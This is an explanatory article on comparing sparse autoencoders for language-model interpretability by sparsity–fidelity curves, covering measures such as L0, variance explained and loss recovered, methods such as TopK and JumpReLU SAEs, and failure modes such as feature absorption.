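# Comparing sparse autoencoders by sparsity–fidelity curves rather than single scores

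## What do sparsity and fidelity measure, and why is one pair of numbers not enough?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activations of a language model. An activation is the list of numbers, often thousands long, that the model computes at some layer for each token (a word or piece of a word) in its input. The SAE rewrites that list as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, and researchers hope that each direction stands for something a person can recognise. Researchers have proposed many ways of training SAEs since 2023. They usually compare them on both sparsity (how few directions the SAE uses at a time) and fidelity (how closely the weighted sum matches the original activation). Training can nearly always improve one at the expense of the other, so researchers compare SAEs over a whole curve of sparsity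 and fidelity values.

A dictionary is needed because single neurons are poor units of explanation. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a one-layer language model in which one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A likely cause is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction across many neurons. This can work if only a few concepts are present at once. An SAE is meant to separate these concepts into individual units. The SAE that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely had 4,096 units, one of which responded to Arabic script. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which that unit was active.

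Early papers call such units "features". *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) calls them "latents" and keeps "feature" for the concepts that the language model itself is supposed to represent, which a latent may or may not capture.

People want few active latents partly because someone can look through 40 latents on a token, but not 4,000. There is also a mathematical reason. When a dictionary has more directions than the activation has dimensions, infinitely many weighted sums produce the same vector, and requiring a sum with few terms narrows the choice.

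### The baseline autoencoder

Most later work starts from the design that Bricken and colleagues used. Write $x$ for an activation with $n$ entries, and $M$ for the SAE's width, which is its number of latents and usually much larger than $n$. An encoder computes the latents' activations:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

$W_{\text{enc}}$ is a learned matrix, the two $b$ terms are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. A latent is therefore either inactive, at exactly zero, or active at some positive strength. A decoder then builds the reconstruction:

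$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one latent's direction, and the entries of $f(x)$ give the amount of each direction to add. Training adjusts all the matrices and offsets to lower this loss, averaged over a large set of activations:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|f(x)\|_1$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 norm, here the sum of the latents' activations, multiplied by a coefficient λ that the researcher chooses. Researchers use the L1 norm as a substitute for the number of active latents, which they would rather limit directly. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) explain in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* that this count changes in whole steps, so it provides no useful gradient for training. They also hold every decoder column at length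 one, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by halving each activation and doubling each direction.

Raising λ increases the penalty on active latents. Latents that reduce the error only slightly fall to zero, so fewer are active and the reconstruction gets worse. Lowering λ does the reverse. The penalty also weakens the latents that stay active, an effect called shrinkage. Suppose a single latent at strength 1 would reconstruct some activation perfectly. At strength $f$ the loss is $(1-f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is smallest at $f = 1 - \lambda/2$ (for λ below 2). With λ = 1, the trained SAE activates the right latent but reconstructs only half of the activation. Later designs (TopK, Gated and JumpReLU SAEs) control sparsity differently, partly to avoid shrinkage.

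λ makes a bad axis for comparing methods, since its effect depends on the scale of the activations, and Lieberum and colleagues report that this scale can vary over several orders of magnitude between parts of a model. Papers instead report the sparsity that training actually produced.

### The measures

The usual measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of latents active on a token:

$$L_0 = \mathbb{E}_x\, \|f(x)\|_0$$

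A lower L0 means a sparser SAE. L0 is an average over tokens, so it doesn't measure how much the number of active latents varies from token to token. An L0 of 40 could come from 40 active latents on every token, or from 10 on most tokens and a few hundred on some.

For fidelity there are several measures. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) divides the squared error by the error of always predicting the mean activation $\bar{x}$:

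$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \bar{x}\|^2}$$

Perfect reconstruction scores 0, and an SAE no better than the constant guess scores 1. Variance explained is 1 − FVU. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) reports the same ratio as normalised MSE (mean squared error).

FVU only compares vectors. An error of a given size might ruin the model's predictions or leave them almost untouched, and delta loss is the test for that. The researcher runs the language model on ordinary text, swaps the activation at one layer for its reconstruction, lets the remaining layers run as normal, and measures how much worse the predictions of the next token become. Writing CE for the model's average cross-entropy loss (lower when the model gave the true next token a higher probability):

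$$\Delta = \mathrm{CE}(\text{reconstruction}) - \mathrm{CE}(\text{original})$$

Zero means no measurable damage. The value is normally positive, but *DLM-Scope* (2026) reports negative values in the shallow layers of a diffusion language model, which generates text by removing noise. In those layers, inserting the reconstruction slightly improved the model's denoising objective.

SAEs with similar FVU can have quite different delta losses. Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs at several sites inside Google's Gemma 2 models and found roughly comparable FVU at all of them, but consistently higher delta loss on the residual stream, the running total through which each layer passes its results to all later ones. They conjecture that this is because a single attention or MLP block (the two components of each layer) contributes only a small part of that total. A large relative error in one block's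 output would then be a small error in the total, while the same relative error in the total itself would degrade the input to every later layer. So a delta loss of 0.1 at two different sites does not mean that the two reconstructions are equally good.

Loss recovered rescales delta loss into a percentage:

$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{CE}(\text{reconstruction}) - \mathrm{CE}(\text{original})}{\mathrm{CE}(\text{zeros}) - \mathrm{CE}(\text{original})}$$

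CE(zeros) is the loss when a vector of zeros replaces the activation. An SAE that does no better than zeros scores 0%, and one that reconstructs the activation perfectly scores 100%. Rajamanoharan and colleagues took this measure and L0 from Bricken and colleagues. *SAEBench*, a suite of tests for SAEs (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), uses an equivalent formula.

### How a high fidelity score can mislead

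Loss recovered can overstate fidelity because its baseline replaces the activation with zeros. Suppose a model's loss is 2.0 on ordinary text, 12.0 with the activation zeroed out, and 2.2 with the SAE's reconstruction. The score is 1 − 0.2/10, or 98%, mostly because deleting a layer's entire output raises the loss so much. A reconstruction that raised the loss by 1.0, a severe degradation for a language model, would still score 90%. The scale also makes real differences look small, since halving the loss increase from 0.2 to 0.1 only moves the score from 98% to 99%.

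Gao and colleagues' largest SAE for GPT-4 had 16 million latents and recovered 98.2% of the loss, measured against the zero baseline. They argued for measuring instead how much pretraining compute a language model would need to reach the same loss. With the SAE's reconstruction in place, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute, a gap that is hard to guess from the 98.2% figure alone. The compute figure may well exaggerate how much performance is lost, because returns to compute diminish and a modest rise in loss therefore corresponds to a large difference in compute.

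In 2023, Bricken and colleagues reported 79% of the loss recovered for their main SAE and 94.5% for a much wider one, but warned in an appendix that the ablated model "may be an especially bad baseline", which would make the percentage an overestimate. The measure is still in use. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) pairs a recovered-loss score with relative reconstruction error, which seems a reasonable compromise. For two SAEs at the same site of the same model, on the same text, loss recovered and delta loss always give the same ranking, since one is a rescaling of the other. But the percentage can mislead readers who treat it as an absolute grade or compare it across models.

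Variance explained has a similar flaw. In many models a few activation entries take enormous values, and most of the variance then lies along a single direction. An SAE that reconstructs this direction well gets a superb score whatever it does elsewhere. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, split the measure in two. If a share $w_1$ of the variance lies along the dominant direction and the SAE reconstructs that part almost exactly, then

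$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{rest}} \approx \frac{\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{total}}}{1 - w_1}$$

Their SAEs on Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction, so the error on total variance was too small by a factor of about 890. The effect is far milder in some models. On Gemma-2-9B, the dominant direction held 70% of the variance, which gives a factor of a little over three by the same formula.

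Even accurate averages of sparsity and fidelity do not show which information a reconstruction preserves. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves in two dimensions that two reconstructions can have the same L0 and the same squared error while each preserves information that the other distorts. In the proof, the first reconstruction has its error in the first coordinate, and the second reconstruction has its error in the other. Someone who needs to read off the first coordinate should therefore prefer the second reconstruction.

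### Comparing two methods

Suppose the measures had none of those flaws, and two research groups each published one SAE, of equal width and for the same layer (the numbers are invented). Method A has an FVU of 0.30 at L0 40, and method B has an FVU of 0.22 at L0 80. B has the lower error but A uses half as many latents, so neither is better on both measures. To compare the methods, we also need A's error at L0 80. B would be better at that setting if A's error were 0.25, but A would be better if it were 0.20.

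Combining both numbers into one score requires deciding how much reduction in error justifies an extra active latent, and nobody has a principled way to decide that. Bricken and colleagues tried a score based on the total information needed to describe the autoencoder and the data. They abandoned it because it did not generally track sparsity or their own judgement of how interpretable the latents were. SAEs with hundreds of active latents could score better than much sparser ones.

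The remedy is a sweep: train several SAEs by each method, alike except for the setting that controls sparsity.

| L0 | FVU, method A | FVU, method B |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| 40 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| 80 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| 160 | 0.14 | 0.15 |

A has the lower error at every L0 in the table. The two autoencoders looked equally good in the original pair of numbers only because the groups had picked different points on their curves.

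Each column shows a method's sparsity–fidelity frontier, the best fidelity the method reaches at each L0. The frontier slopes because a given training method at a fixed width typically cannot gain sparsity without losing fidelity, as Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) write in *Jumping Ahead*. A Pareto improvement is a gain on one of the two measures without a loss on the other. For whole methods, it means a curve that is better at every L0 compared, so A is a Pareto improvement over B between L0 values of 20 and 160. The table does not cover values outside that range. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still plots its results this way, with both delta loss and variance explained shown against L0 separately for each width.

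There are two ways to read the gap between the curves. Reading vertically fixes L0 and compares errors: at 80 active latents, A leaves 0.20 of the variance unexplained and B leaves 0.22. A horizontal reading fixes the error and compares L0. A reaches an FVU of 0.20 with 80 latents. B passes through that value somewhere between 80 and 160, so finding the point takes interpolation. Gao and colleagues interpolate along straight lines between points on logarithmic axes, and the same procedure here gives

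$$L_0 = 80 \times 2^{\,t}, \qquad t = \frac{\ln(0.22/0.20)}{\ln(0.22/0.15)} \approx 0.25$$

or about 95 latents. B needs roughly 19% more active latents for the same fidelity. Interpolating on ordinary axes would give about 103, so a paper that makes horizontal claims from a coarse sweep ought to say how it filled the gaps. The horizontal reading often sounds more impressive than the vertical one, although both describe the same two curves. Here the 19% corresponds to a difference of 0.02 in FVU.

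Curves can also cross. If B had reached 0.12 at L0 160 instead of 0.15, the lines would meet at an L0 of about 104, with A better below that and B better above. Neither method would then be a Pareto improvement over the other, and a useful comparison would give the range in which each one leads. An average over the sweep would hide the crossing, and the method it favored would depend on where the sweep started and stopped. A crossing may also result from problems in training. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that some of their curves did not improve steadily as L0 rose, which they attributed to difficulties in training SAEs, so a crossing that depends on one point is worth checking with a repeat run.

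A single point per SAE is sometimes enough to rank two SAEs. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) lists results for SAEs of equal width on the model Qwen3-8B. Two SAEs trained on the same small amount of data, selected in different ways, recovered 0.948 of the loss at L0 340 and 0.923 at L0 315, so neither is better on both measures. But an SAE trained on much more data recovered 0.958 at L0 279, against 0.954 at L0 300 for one trained on a tenth as much. The first of these is better on both measures, so it ranks higher however sparsity is weighed against fidelity, although a margin of 0.004 is small. This result also suggests that the higher-ranked SAE's method is better near that L0, provided its curve slopes the usual way, but it doesn't show how the methods compare at an L0 of 50.

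Comparisons between SAEs also depend on width and layer. A wider SAE has more directions to choose from for each token, so it reaches a lower error more easily with the same number of active latents. Gao and colleagues therefore consider it unfair to compare errors across widths. *DLM-Scope* reports that deeper layers typically need a larger L0 for comparable fidelity, so a method tested on a shallow layer can look better than a rival tested on a deeper one for reasons unrelated to training.

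## How is the curve drawn, and what have the main papers found with it?

A fair comparison holds width, layer and text fixed and varies only the sparsity. Rajamanoharan and colleagues followed what is now the usual procedure in July 2024, when they introduced JumpReLU SAEs:

1. Choose a language model, a layer, a site within that layer, a width and a training set. They used Google's Gemma 2 9B, three sites at each of layers 9, 20 and 31, about 131,000 latents, and 8 billion training tokens, by which point the training curves had flattened.
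2. Train several SAEs by each method, changing only λ (for methods with a penalty) or K, the number of latents kept (for TopK).
3. Run every SAE on the same text, separate from the training data, and record L0 and fidelity. They used 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens and left out the special tokens that mark padding and the start and end of a sequence.
4. Plot one point per SAE, with L0 on the horizontal axis, and join up each method's points.
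5. Interpolate wherever the comparison needs an L0 that one of the methods did not hit.

Interpolation is necessary because λ controls L0 only indirectly. Gao and colleagues wanted to compare methods at an L0 of exactly 128, which only TopK can guarantee, so they interpolated between the other methods' points. Another option is to train towards a target L0 with the penalty $\lambda\,(\|f(x)\|_0 / L_0^{\text{target}} - 1)^2$, which grows as the number of active latents moves away from the target in either direction.

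Training one TopK SAE and then changing how many latents it may use doesn't trace out the whole curve for the method. When Gao and colleagues tried this, the error kept falling for values of K slightly above the one used in training, then rose substantially. They also found that training a ReLU SAE with a weak penalty and then discarding the smallest activations sometimes worked better than training with a stronger penalty. A ReLU baseline without this step can therefore understate how well ReLU SAEs can do.

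### What has to match

The results depend on the test text. Lieberum and colleagues found that their Gemma 2 SAEs damaged predictions least on mathematics problems and most on Europarl, a multilingual collection of European Parliament proceedings, probably because the SAEs were trained mostly on English text. Sequence length also affects the results, because the SAEs' reconstruction error was close to zero on the first tokens of a sequence and rose rapidly over the next few. Lieberum and colleagues tested on sequences of 1,024 tokens and Gao and colleagues on sequences of 64, so errors from the two papers should not be plotted together.

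SAEs should also be compared at the same width, but for a different reason. We use a language model for its predictions, so a lower loss is useful however the model achieves it. Gao and colleagues point out that we train an SAE to get its latents, and reconstruction is only a check on them. Specifying which 32 latents are active takes about 330 bits at a width of 16,384 and about 520 bits at a width of a million, so the wider SAE can encode more information about the activation even if its latents are no better.

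Lieberum and colleagues drew a separate curve for each SAE width on the residual stream of Gemma 2 9B, with widths doubling from 16,384 to 524,288 latents. Wider SAEs had lower delta loss at a given L0. The comparison across widths is imperfect because the narrowest SAEs were trained on 4 billion tokens and the others on 8 billion, but this may matter little, since narrow SAEs need fewer tokens to converge.

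Two SAEs of equal nominal width can also differ in how many latents they use, because some latents stop activating during training and never recover. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents were "dead" in this way when they took no countermeasures, but only 7% were in their 16-million-latent SAE, where they used a special initialisation and an extra loss term to prevent this.

Default settings don't reliably produce comparable sparsity. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) compares eight SAE designs on OthelloGPT, a small model trained on moves in the board game Othello. At each design's default settings, L0 ranged from 32.5 to 1,808. Differences between the SAEs could therefore have come from the design or from the sparsity, so the researchers retuned all eight to the same sparsity level for the main comparison. This allows a vertical reading at that level but not elsewhere on the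 curve.

### How four methods moved the curve

In the baseline SAE, each latent's activation has two roles. Whether it is above zero determines if the latent is active, and its size determines how much of the latent's direction the decoder adds. Only the first role needs a sparsity penalty, but the L1 penalty acts on both, which causes shrinkage. In April 2024, Rajamanoharan and colleagues separated the two roles in the Gated SAE:

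$$\tilde f(x) = \mathbb{1}\big[W_{\text{gate}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{gate}} > 0\big] \odot \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{mag}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{mag}}\big)$$

The first factor is 1 for active latents and 0 for the rest. The second gives their strengths, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The two matrices share their directions and differ only in a scale for each latent, so the design adds few parameters. The penalty applies only to the gate. The gate's jump from 0 to 1 has no useful gradient, so training penalises the positive part of the gate's input. Training also requires those values to give a good reconstruction through a frozen copy of the decoder.

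That extra reconstruction increases the compute needed for a training step by up to 50%. To match this, Rajamanoharan and colleagues gave the baseline SAEs 50% more latents, which if anything favours the baseline on error. They swept λ on a one-layer model, Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B. Gated SAEs were a Pareto improvement at every site tested, and at many sites they needed about half as many active latents for the same loss recovered. This compares the curves horizontally, so the vertical gap, which is the difference in loss recovered at the same number of active latents, may be small.

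Removing shrinkage explained only a small part of the Gated SAE's gain over the baseline. Rajamanoharan and colleagues froze a trained baseline SAE and learned a new scale and offset for each latent. This removed the shrinkage but left a significant gap, which they attribute to the Gated SAE's better encoder and decoder directions. They also acknowledge that pruning weak activations, which takes little compute, might have closed some of the gap.

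Gao and colleagues dropped the sparsity penalty in June 2024. A TopK SAE computes a value for every latent, keeps the K largest and sets the rest to zero. This fixes L0 at K, so training only has to reduce the reconstruction error and prevent dead latents. At 32,768 latents, TopK had a better curve than ReLU SAEs and was comparable to Gated SAEs on error. It did better on downstream loss, beating the other activation functions they tried on GPT-2 small at 131,072 latents. Its lead over ReLU at an L0 of 128 also grew with the number of latents, so testing only small SAEs would have understated it.

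JumpReLU SAEs give each latent its own learned threshold θ. Values above the threshold pass through unchanged, and values below it become zero. Suppose a latent's encoder value is 1.0 when its concept is present and 0.3 when it is absent. A ReLU can only remove the 0.3 by subtracting 0.3 from every value, which reduces the true activation to 0.7. A JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.5 removes the 0.3 and keeps the full 1.0.

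Training penalises L0 directly, even though the count of active latents changes in jumps. The trick is that the loss averaged over many activations changes smoothly with the threshold:

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]}{\partial \theta_i} = \big(\mathbb{E}[I_i \mid \pi_i = \theta_i] - \lambda\big)\, p_i(\theta_i)$$

Here $\pi_i$ is latent i's encoder value, $p_i(\theta_i)$ is the density of such values at the threshold, and $I_i$ measures how much the reconstruction error would rise if the threshold cut off an activation there. Training estimates this from values in a narrow window around the threshold. The threshold rises when borderline activations reduce the error by less than λ and falls when they reduce it by more.

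On Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU SAEs consistently had lower delta loss than Gated SAEs at a given L0, and were as good as TopK SAEs or slightly better. Rajamanoharan and colleagues call this a "mild improvement". Part of the lead over Gated SAEs may come from latents that are active on over 10% of tokens, which JumpReLU and TopK SAEs have more of. These make up less than 0.06% of the width, but 0.06% of 131,072 is about 79, and 79 such latents would account for about 8 or more of the active latents on an average token. Rajamanoharan and colleagues suggest that Gated SAEs may already be close to the best curve possible without such latents.

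TopK gives every token the same number of latents, however simple or complicated the token is. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) relaxes this by keeping the largest n × k activations across a batch of n tokens. For example, if k = 2 and a batch has one token with latent values 5, 4 and 3 and another with 2 and 1, TopK keeps 5, 4, 2 and 1. BatchTopK keeps 5, 4, 3 and 2, so the first token gets three latents and the second gets one. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the ranking, so that a token's latents don't depend on the rest of its batch. On Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK outperformed TopK across different values of k. It also reconstructed activations better than JumpReLU, but beat it on downstream loss only at k = 16, so their ranking depended on the fidelity measure.

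The ranking of these newer methods varies between papers. Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs with 65,000 latents on Gemma 2 2B for SAEBench. Below an L0 of 100, they ranked BatchTopK first, then TopK, then JumpReLU, and most of the differences shrank at higher L0. The JumpReLU paper had found JumpReLU slightly ahead of TopK, but it used different models and widths, and it trained its SAEs on 8 billion tokens where SAEBench used 500 million. The ReLU baseline did poorly much more consistently. It came last in SAEBench and lost to Gated and TopK SAEs in the papers that introduced them.

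### How far one method's score can move

Gao and colleagues fitted a formula for the normalised MSE of their TopK SAEs on GPT-4, with n for the width and k for the number of active latents:

$$L(n,k) = e^{\alpha + \beta_k \ln k + \beta_n \ln n + \gamma \ln k \ln n} + e^{\zeta + \eta \ln k}$$

The fitted values are α = −0.50, β_k = 0.26, β_n = −0.017, γ = −0.042, ζ = −1.32 and η = −0.085. The first term shrinks as the SAE gets wider. The second does not depend on n, so it is the error that would remain at any width.

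For n = 1 million and k = 32, the two terms are 0.158 and 0.199, which gives a normalised MSE of 0.36. At k = 128 they are 0.101 and 0.177, which gives 0.28. Two papers could therefore report different scores for the same method because they chose different values of k.

Widening the SAE to 16 million latents while keeping k at 32 would lower the error to about 0.30. By this formula, multiplying the width by sixteen reduces the error less than quadrupling the number of active latents. Because γ is negative, extra width helps more when k is large. The formula describes SAEs trained to convergence and holds only for small k, since reconstruction becomes trivial as k approaches the number of entries in the activation.

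### A frontier without L0 on its axes

Some papers draw a frontier between quite different quantities. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, compared SAEs with two alternatives at the research group EleutherAI. A transcoder reads the input to an MLP block and predicts the block's output through a sparse hidden layer, whereas an SAE at the same place reads the output and rebuilds it. One attraction, according to the *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper*, is that with attention patterns held fixed, the direct connections between two transcoders' latents become linear, which makes it easier to trace how one affects another. A skip transcoder adds a direct linear path from input to output:

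$$f(x) = W_2\,\mathrm{TopK}(W_1 x + b_1) + W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b_2$$

Their main plot shows the increase in the language model's loss against an automated interpretability score. For the score, one language model explains a latent from examples, and a second uses the explanation to judge which passages activate the latent ("detection") and whether the highlighted tokens are the ones that activate it ("fuzzing"). The score averages the two accuracies over about 500 latents. The points along each curve differ in L0, which is on neither axis, because they come from training with k = 32, 64 and 128 (only 32 and 64 at one of the three widths).

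The scores below average the paper's separate results for fuzzing and detection.

| Model | Width | k | Score, SAE | Score, skip transcoder | Loss increase, SAE | Loss increase, skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 32,768 | 32 | 72.4% | 83.7% | 1.10% | 0.73% |
| Pythia-160M | 32,768 | 64 | 69.5% | 84.0% | 0.79% | 0.59% |
| Pythia-410M | 65,536 | 32 | 75.6% | 86.7% | 0.49% | 0.43% |
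| Llama 3.2 1B | 131,072 | 32 | 74.5% | 82.6% | 1.50% | 1.00% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 131,072 | 32 | 78.2% | 82.1% | 1.60% | 0.53% |

Skip transcoders are better on both measures in every row. The evidence for plain transcoders is weaker than the paper's title suggests. On Pythia-160M at k = 32, they scored 82.1% for interpretability, far above the SAE, but increased the loss by 1.23%, slightly more than the SAE did. At k = 64, they increased the loss by 1.46%. More active latents should make this figure smaller, so noise or a training problem may have affected the result.

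The skip transcoder's lower loss also comes partly from its linear path, which k doesn't include. That path uses every entry of the input on every token, so the transcoder's output, unlike an SAE's reconstruction, is not just a sum of 32 latents. Paulo and colleagues leave interpreting the path to future work. For someone who wants sparse parts that are easy to explain, the result is still strong evidence in favour of skip transcoders on MLP blocks, but it doesn't show that they would do better than SAEs on a sparsity–fidelity curve whose sparsity measure included the linear path.

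### Sweeps in recent practice

The SAE scores for Pythia-160M in the table fell from 72.4% to 69.5% when k doubled. Karvonen and colleagues found that many SAE evaluations correlate strongly with sparsity in this way, so a new method can seem to improve a score only because its SAEs have a different L0 from the baseline's. They advise training several SAEs with L0 between 20 and 200, alongside directly comparable baselines. Training several SAEs also helps to separate a real improvement from noise in a single training run.

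Recent work follows this advice unevenly. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, which presents Alibaba's SAEs for the Qwen3 models, plots sparsity against fidelity at only two levels, L0 of 80 and 160, averaged over all layers. Variance explained barely changed between the two, while delta loss generally improved at 160. Two points can show the direction of a trade-off, but not where the curve bends or whether two curves cross outside that range. The averaging also hides a sharp drop in the SAEs' ability to preserve predictions around layers 2 to 4, followed by a gradual recovery. *DLM-Scope* instead plots a full sweep for each layer.

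*AdaptiveK* (Yao, Zhang and Du, 2025) introduces an SAE that predicts how complex a text is from the language model's activations and uses between 20 and 320 latents accordingly. The paper compares this SAE with the frontiers of seven other methods on eight language models, all at a width of 16,384. It had lower error at equivalent sparsity on all three fidelity measures (squared error, unexplained variance and cosine similarity), and some baselines needed more than ten times as many active latents to match it. But all three measures compare vectors, so the frontiers do not show how much each SAE disturbs the language model's predictions. The training set was also small, with 250,000 activations, one from the last token of each text, against 500 million tokens in SAEBench. The ranking might change with more training, because some methods may need more data than others.

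Google's second release of SAEs makes denser comparisons easier for other researchers. According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, it includes larger sweeps over width and L0 at four depths in every model, with residual-stream SAEs of up to a million latents. The new SAEs also use JumpReLU, but their training adds a penalty that prevents very frequently active latents from forming. They therefore lose any fidelity that such latents contributed to the original JumpReLU curves, and a comparison between the two generations would have to allow for that.

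## Does a better curve mean that the autoencoder has found the right features?

Gao and colleagues point out that an SAE with unlimited width and one active latent per token could reconstruct every activation perfectly by having a separate latent for each one. Its L0 would be 1 and its error zero, so no SAE could do better on the curve. But it would be a lookup table, and we would learn nothing from it about which concepts an activation contains or what two activations have in common.

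Real SAEs have finite width, and comparing them at equal width stops a method from getting a better curve simply by adding latents. The same problem can still occur on a smaller scale, because at any width one latent that represents a combination of features can replace several separate latents. This improves the curve but makes the combined latent easy to misinterpret.

Nobody has a list of the features that a real language model represents, so much of the evidence comes from synthetic data. Researchers choose the feature directions, add a few of them together to make each activation, train an SAE on these activations, and check whether its latents point in the chosen directions.

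### Feature absorption

Some concepts imply others. Every pig is a mammal, to take an example from Karvonen and colleagues, so a model that represents both concepts would have both active on a token about a pig. Suppose that 30% of the tokens about mammals are about pigs, and compare two dictionaries:

| | Separate "mammal" and "pig" latents | "Mammal except pig" and "pig" latents |
|---|---|---|
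| Active latents on a pig token | 2 | 1 |
| Active latents on other mammal tokens | 1 | 1 |
| Average per mammal token | 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.3 | 1.0 |

In the second dictionary, the "pig" latent's direction is the sum of the mammal and pig directions, so the two dictionaries give identical reconstructions. The second uses fewer latents and therefore does better on the curve, even though its apparent "mammal" latent never activates on pigs.

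The usual training methods all favour the second dictionary. If the directions have length one, the L1 penalty on a pig token is 2 with the first dictionary and √2, or about 1.41, with the second. A TopK SAE can't lower its L0, but it can use the spare latent to reduce the error elsewhere.

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) named this effect and proved that it lowers the training loss. In a toy model with four features, an SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently. When one feature occurred only alongside another, more general one, the SAE absorbed the general feature into the latent for the specific one.

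They found the same thing in Gemma-2-2B. One latent in a Gemma Scope SAE seemed to detect tokens that start with S, but it was inactive on the token "short", where a latent for the word "short" was active instead. They had located a "starts with S" direction with a linear probe, which is a linear classifier trained on the model's activations to detect a labelled concept. The "short" latent was only about a fifth as similar to this direction as the first latent was, but it was about five times as active on "short" as the first latent typically was on its own tokens, so it contributed a similar amount of that direction. Setting the "short" latent to zero strongly affected the model's ability to name the word's first letter, but had no significant effect once they had removed the latent's "starts with S" component.

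Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of open-source ones. Changing the width or L0 sometimes helped but did not solve the problem. Absorption matters most to people who want to use a latent as a detector, because a latent can look right on all its strongest examples and still miss cases for no apparent reason.

### Too few active latents

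Absorption happens only when one feature implies another. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) shows that weaker correlations also make an autoencoder mix features if its L0 is too low.

Their main toy model has 50 orthogonal features in a 100-dimensional space. On average, 11 features are active at a time, which they call the true L0. A BatchTopK SAE trained at an L0 of 11 learned the features exactly. At an L0 of 18, the SAE still learned many features correctly but mixed others. At 5, every latent was a mixture of features, and the latents for common features were the worst affected.

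They then built an SAE by hand from the correct directions and limited it to an L0 of 5. Its mean squared error was 4.88, against 2.73 for the trained SAE. If we chose between them by a sparsity–fidelity plot, we would therefore reject the correct dictionary and keep one in which every latent was wrong.

Mixing features lowers the error because an SAE with too few active latents must leave out some of the features present. Suppose feature 1 occurs alone on 40% of tokens and together with feature 2 on another 40%, always at strength 1, and neither occurs on the rest. The SAE can use only one latent per token. If it uses a correct latent for feature 1, it misses feature 2 on 40% of tokens, so its average squared error is 0.4. A latent that points along 0.6 of feature 1 plus 0.4 of feature 2 has an error of 0.31 when feature 1 is alone and 0.08 when both are present, which averages to 0.15 over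 all tokens.

In the paper's example, feature 2 never occurs without feature 1, so absorption would do even better. The error would be zero with one latent for feature 1 and another for the sum of the two features.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove two theorems about SAEs that use the same directions for encoding and decoding and have no learned offsets. In the first, there are two features and two latents, and only one latent may be active at a time. If more than one feature is active on average, the SAE with the lowest expected error mixes the two features.

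The second theorem covers any number of features and any limit K. Start from the correct dictionary and tilt latent i slightly towards feature j, by an amount ε. On some tokens latent i is active and feature j is present, but feature j's own latent misses the top K. There the tilt reduces the error in proportion to ε. On other tokens any harm is proportional to ε², which is much smaller for a small tilt. The slope of the expected error at ε = 0 is

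$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{d\varepsilon} = -2\,P(A)\,\mathbb{E}[m_i m_j \mid A]$$

where A is the event that a token is of the first kind, and $m_i$ and $m_j$ are the strengths of the two features. The slope is negative whenever such tokens exist. The correct dictionary is then not even a local minimum of the error, so training would move away from it even if it started there.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso confirmed this in a smaller experiment. They gave an SAE the correct dictionary for five features with a true L0 of 2, then continued training at an L0 of 1.8. The latents for four of the features picked up some of the fifth, with the same sign as its correlation with those four. They suggest that in a language model, a latent for French poetry might contain a small negative amount of the Harry Potter feature.

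The theorem doesn't fully account for this result. According to the formula, tilting towards any feature that sometimes co-occurs reduces the error, whatever the correlation. But the experiments showed no mixing at zero correlation, and negative mixing at negative correlation. The difference may arise because the theorem leaves out offsets. An SAE with an offset can add a missing feature's average strength to every reconstruction, so mixing reduces the error only when the features are correlated.

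A low L0 early in training can also cause lasting errors. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started training at an L0 of 20 and lowered it to the correct 11, the SAE still learned the right features, but when they started at 2 and raised it to 11, many latents stayed wrong.

### Looking for a suitable L0

Nobody knows the true L0 of a real language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a measure that doesn't require it. It is the average absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of latent directions:

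$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{1}{\binom{M}{2}} \sum_{i<j} \big|\cos(d_i, d_j)\big|$$

Here M is the number of latents and $d_i$ is latent i's direction. If two latents for unrelated concepts each absorb some of a third feature, their directions become more similar. For example, with 0.3 of the third feature in each, their cosine similarity rises from 0 to 0.09. In the toy models, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at the true L0.

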